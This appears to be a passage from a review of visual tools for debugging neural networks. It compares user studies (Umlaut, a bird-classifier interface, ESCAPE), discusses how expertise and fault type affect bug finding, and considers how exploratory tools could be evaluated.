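In the Umlaut study, people without expert knowledge found almost every bug. In the bird study, some participants without computer vision experience found one fault or none, and they didn't know where to begin. The amount of guidance probably explains part of this difference. Umlaut names the likely error and suggests new code, while the bird interface leaves people to decide what to examine and what it means. Its designers avoided guidance so they could observe how people chose to work, and several participants asked for more.

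But experience didn't always help. Experienced people got the highest scores in the bird study, but also the three low scores that the researchers left out of their charts. Most experienced participants relied on the saliency maps they already knew, while less experienced ones explored more kinds of explanation. Describing participants only as "experts" can therefore hide large differences in how they use a system.

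How much these systems help also depends on the kind of fault. A learning rate of −1,000 is wrong for practically any classifier, so software can detect it with a rule. But a network trained on cacti can have a sensible learning rate, and there is no general rule that cacti are irrelevant to woodpeckers, so finding that fault takes a person who looks at the photographs and knows something about birds. A saliency map, however, wouldn't reveal a dropout rate of 0.8. Visual displays can therefore help most with faults in data and learned representations, though the experienced developers in the interviews tended to investigate those last.

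People also search differently when they know there is something to find. Schoop told participants that each program had several bugs and that a correct version could reach 77 percent accuracy. The bird study's participants had to decide whether anything was wrong, and they often overlooked faults that caused no errors. Developers in ordinary work don't know how many faults to expect either, so they might find a smaller share of them with Umlaut than Schoop's participants did. Schoop's comparison between the two conditions is more reliable, because participants had the same information in both.

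ESCAPE's controlled study suggests that a visual system can help people find data faults too, since its users found the planted links to cages and grass more often than people with simpler displays did. But the planted faults were again of the kind the system was built to reveal. Together with the Umlaut study, this is reasonable evidence that a tool designed for a particular kind of fault helps people find it. None of these studies compares several tools on a network whose faults nobody knew in advance.

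### Can a timed task measure exploration?

It may be unfair to judge an exploratory system, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, by how quickly people reach a final diagnosis. A timed test has a fixed list of right answers, so a participant who discovers a real fault that the researchers didn't plant gets no credit and loses time. In the bird study, people came across some hidden faults while investigating something else, and a 15-minute limit leaves little room for this. La Rosa and colleagues point out that the right kind of evaluation depends on the research question.

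The bird study gives this objection some support. Five participants suggested changing the classes, for example by separating male and female pine grosbeaks. A score that counted only faults would not reflect the value of such a specific proposal. But nobody retrained the network with the new classes, so it isn't known whether the proposal would have worked.

The objection also assumes that someone will test the hypotheses. In the interviews, only three of 18 people described a direct test, and most of the 67 surveyed systems don't support direct tests. When developers don't test, a display that produces many plausible explanations could do harm, because they may adopt the first one that looks convincing. The participant who blamed colour for most of the bird classifier's mistakes shows how this can happen.

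Researchers can also measure exploration without timing people, as the ESCAPE study did when it scored people's reports of planted concepts. For faults that nobody planted, researchers could give two teams the same network for a week and let only one team use the visual system. Each team would write down its hypotheses, and independent researchers would test them all without knowing which team proposed each one.

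Suppose the team with the system proposes 20 causes and the other team proposes eight, and five from each list turn out to be real. Both teams have found the same number of real causes, but the team with the system has 15 false leads to rule out instead of three. If each one takes a day of retraining to test, that team spends 12 more days on testing.
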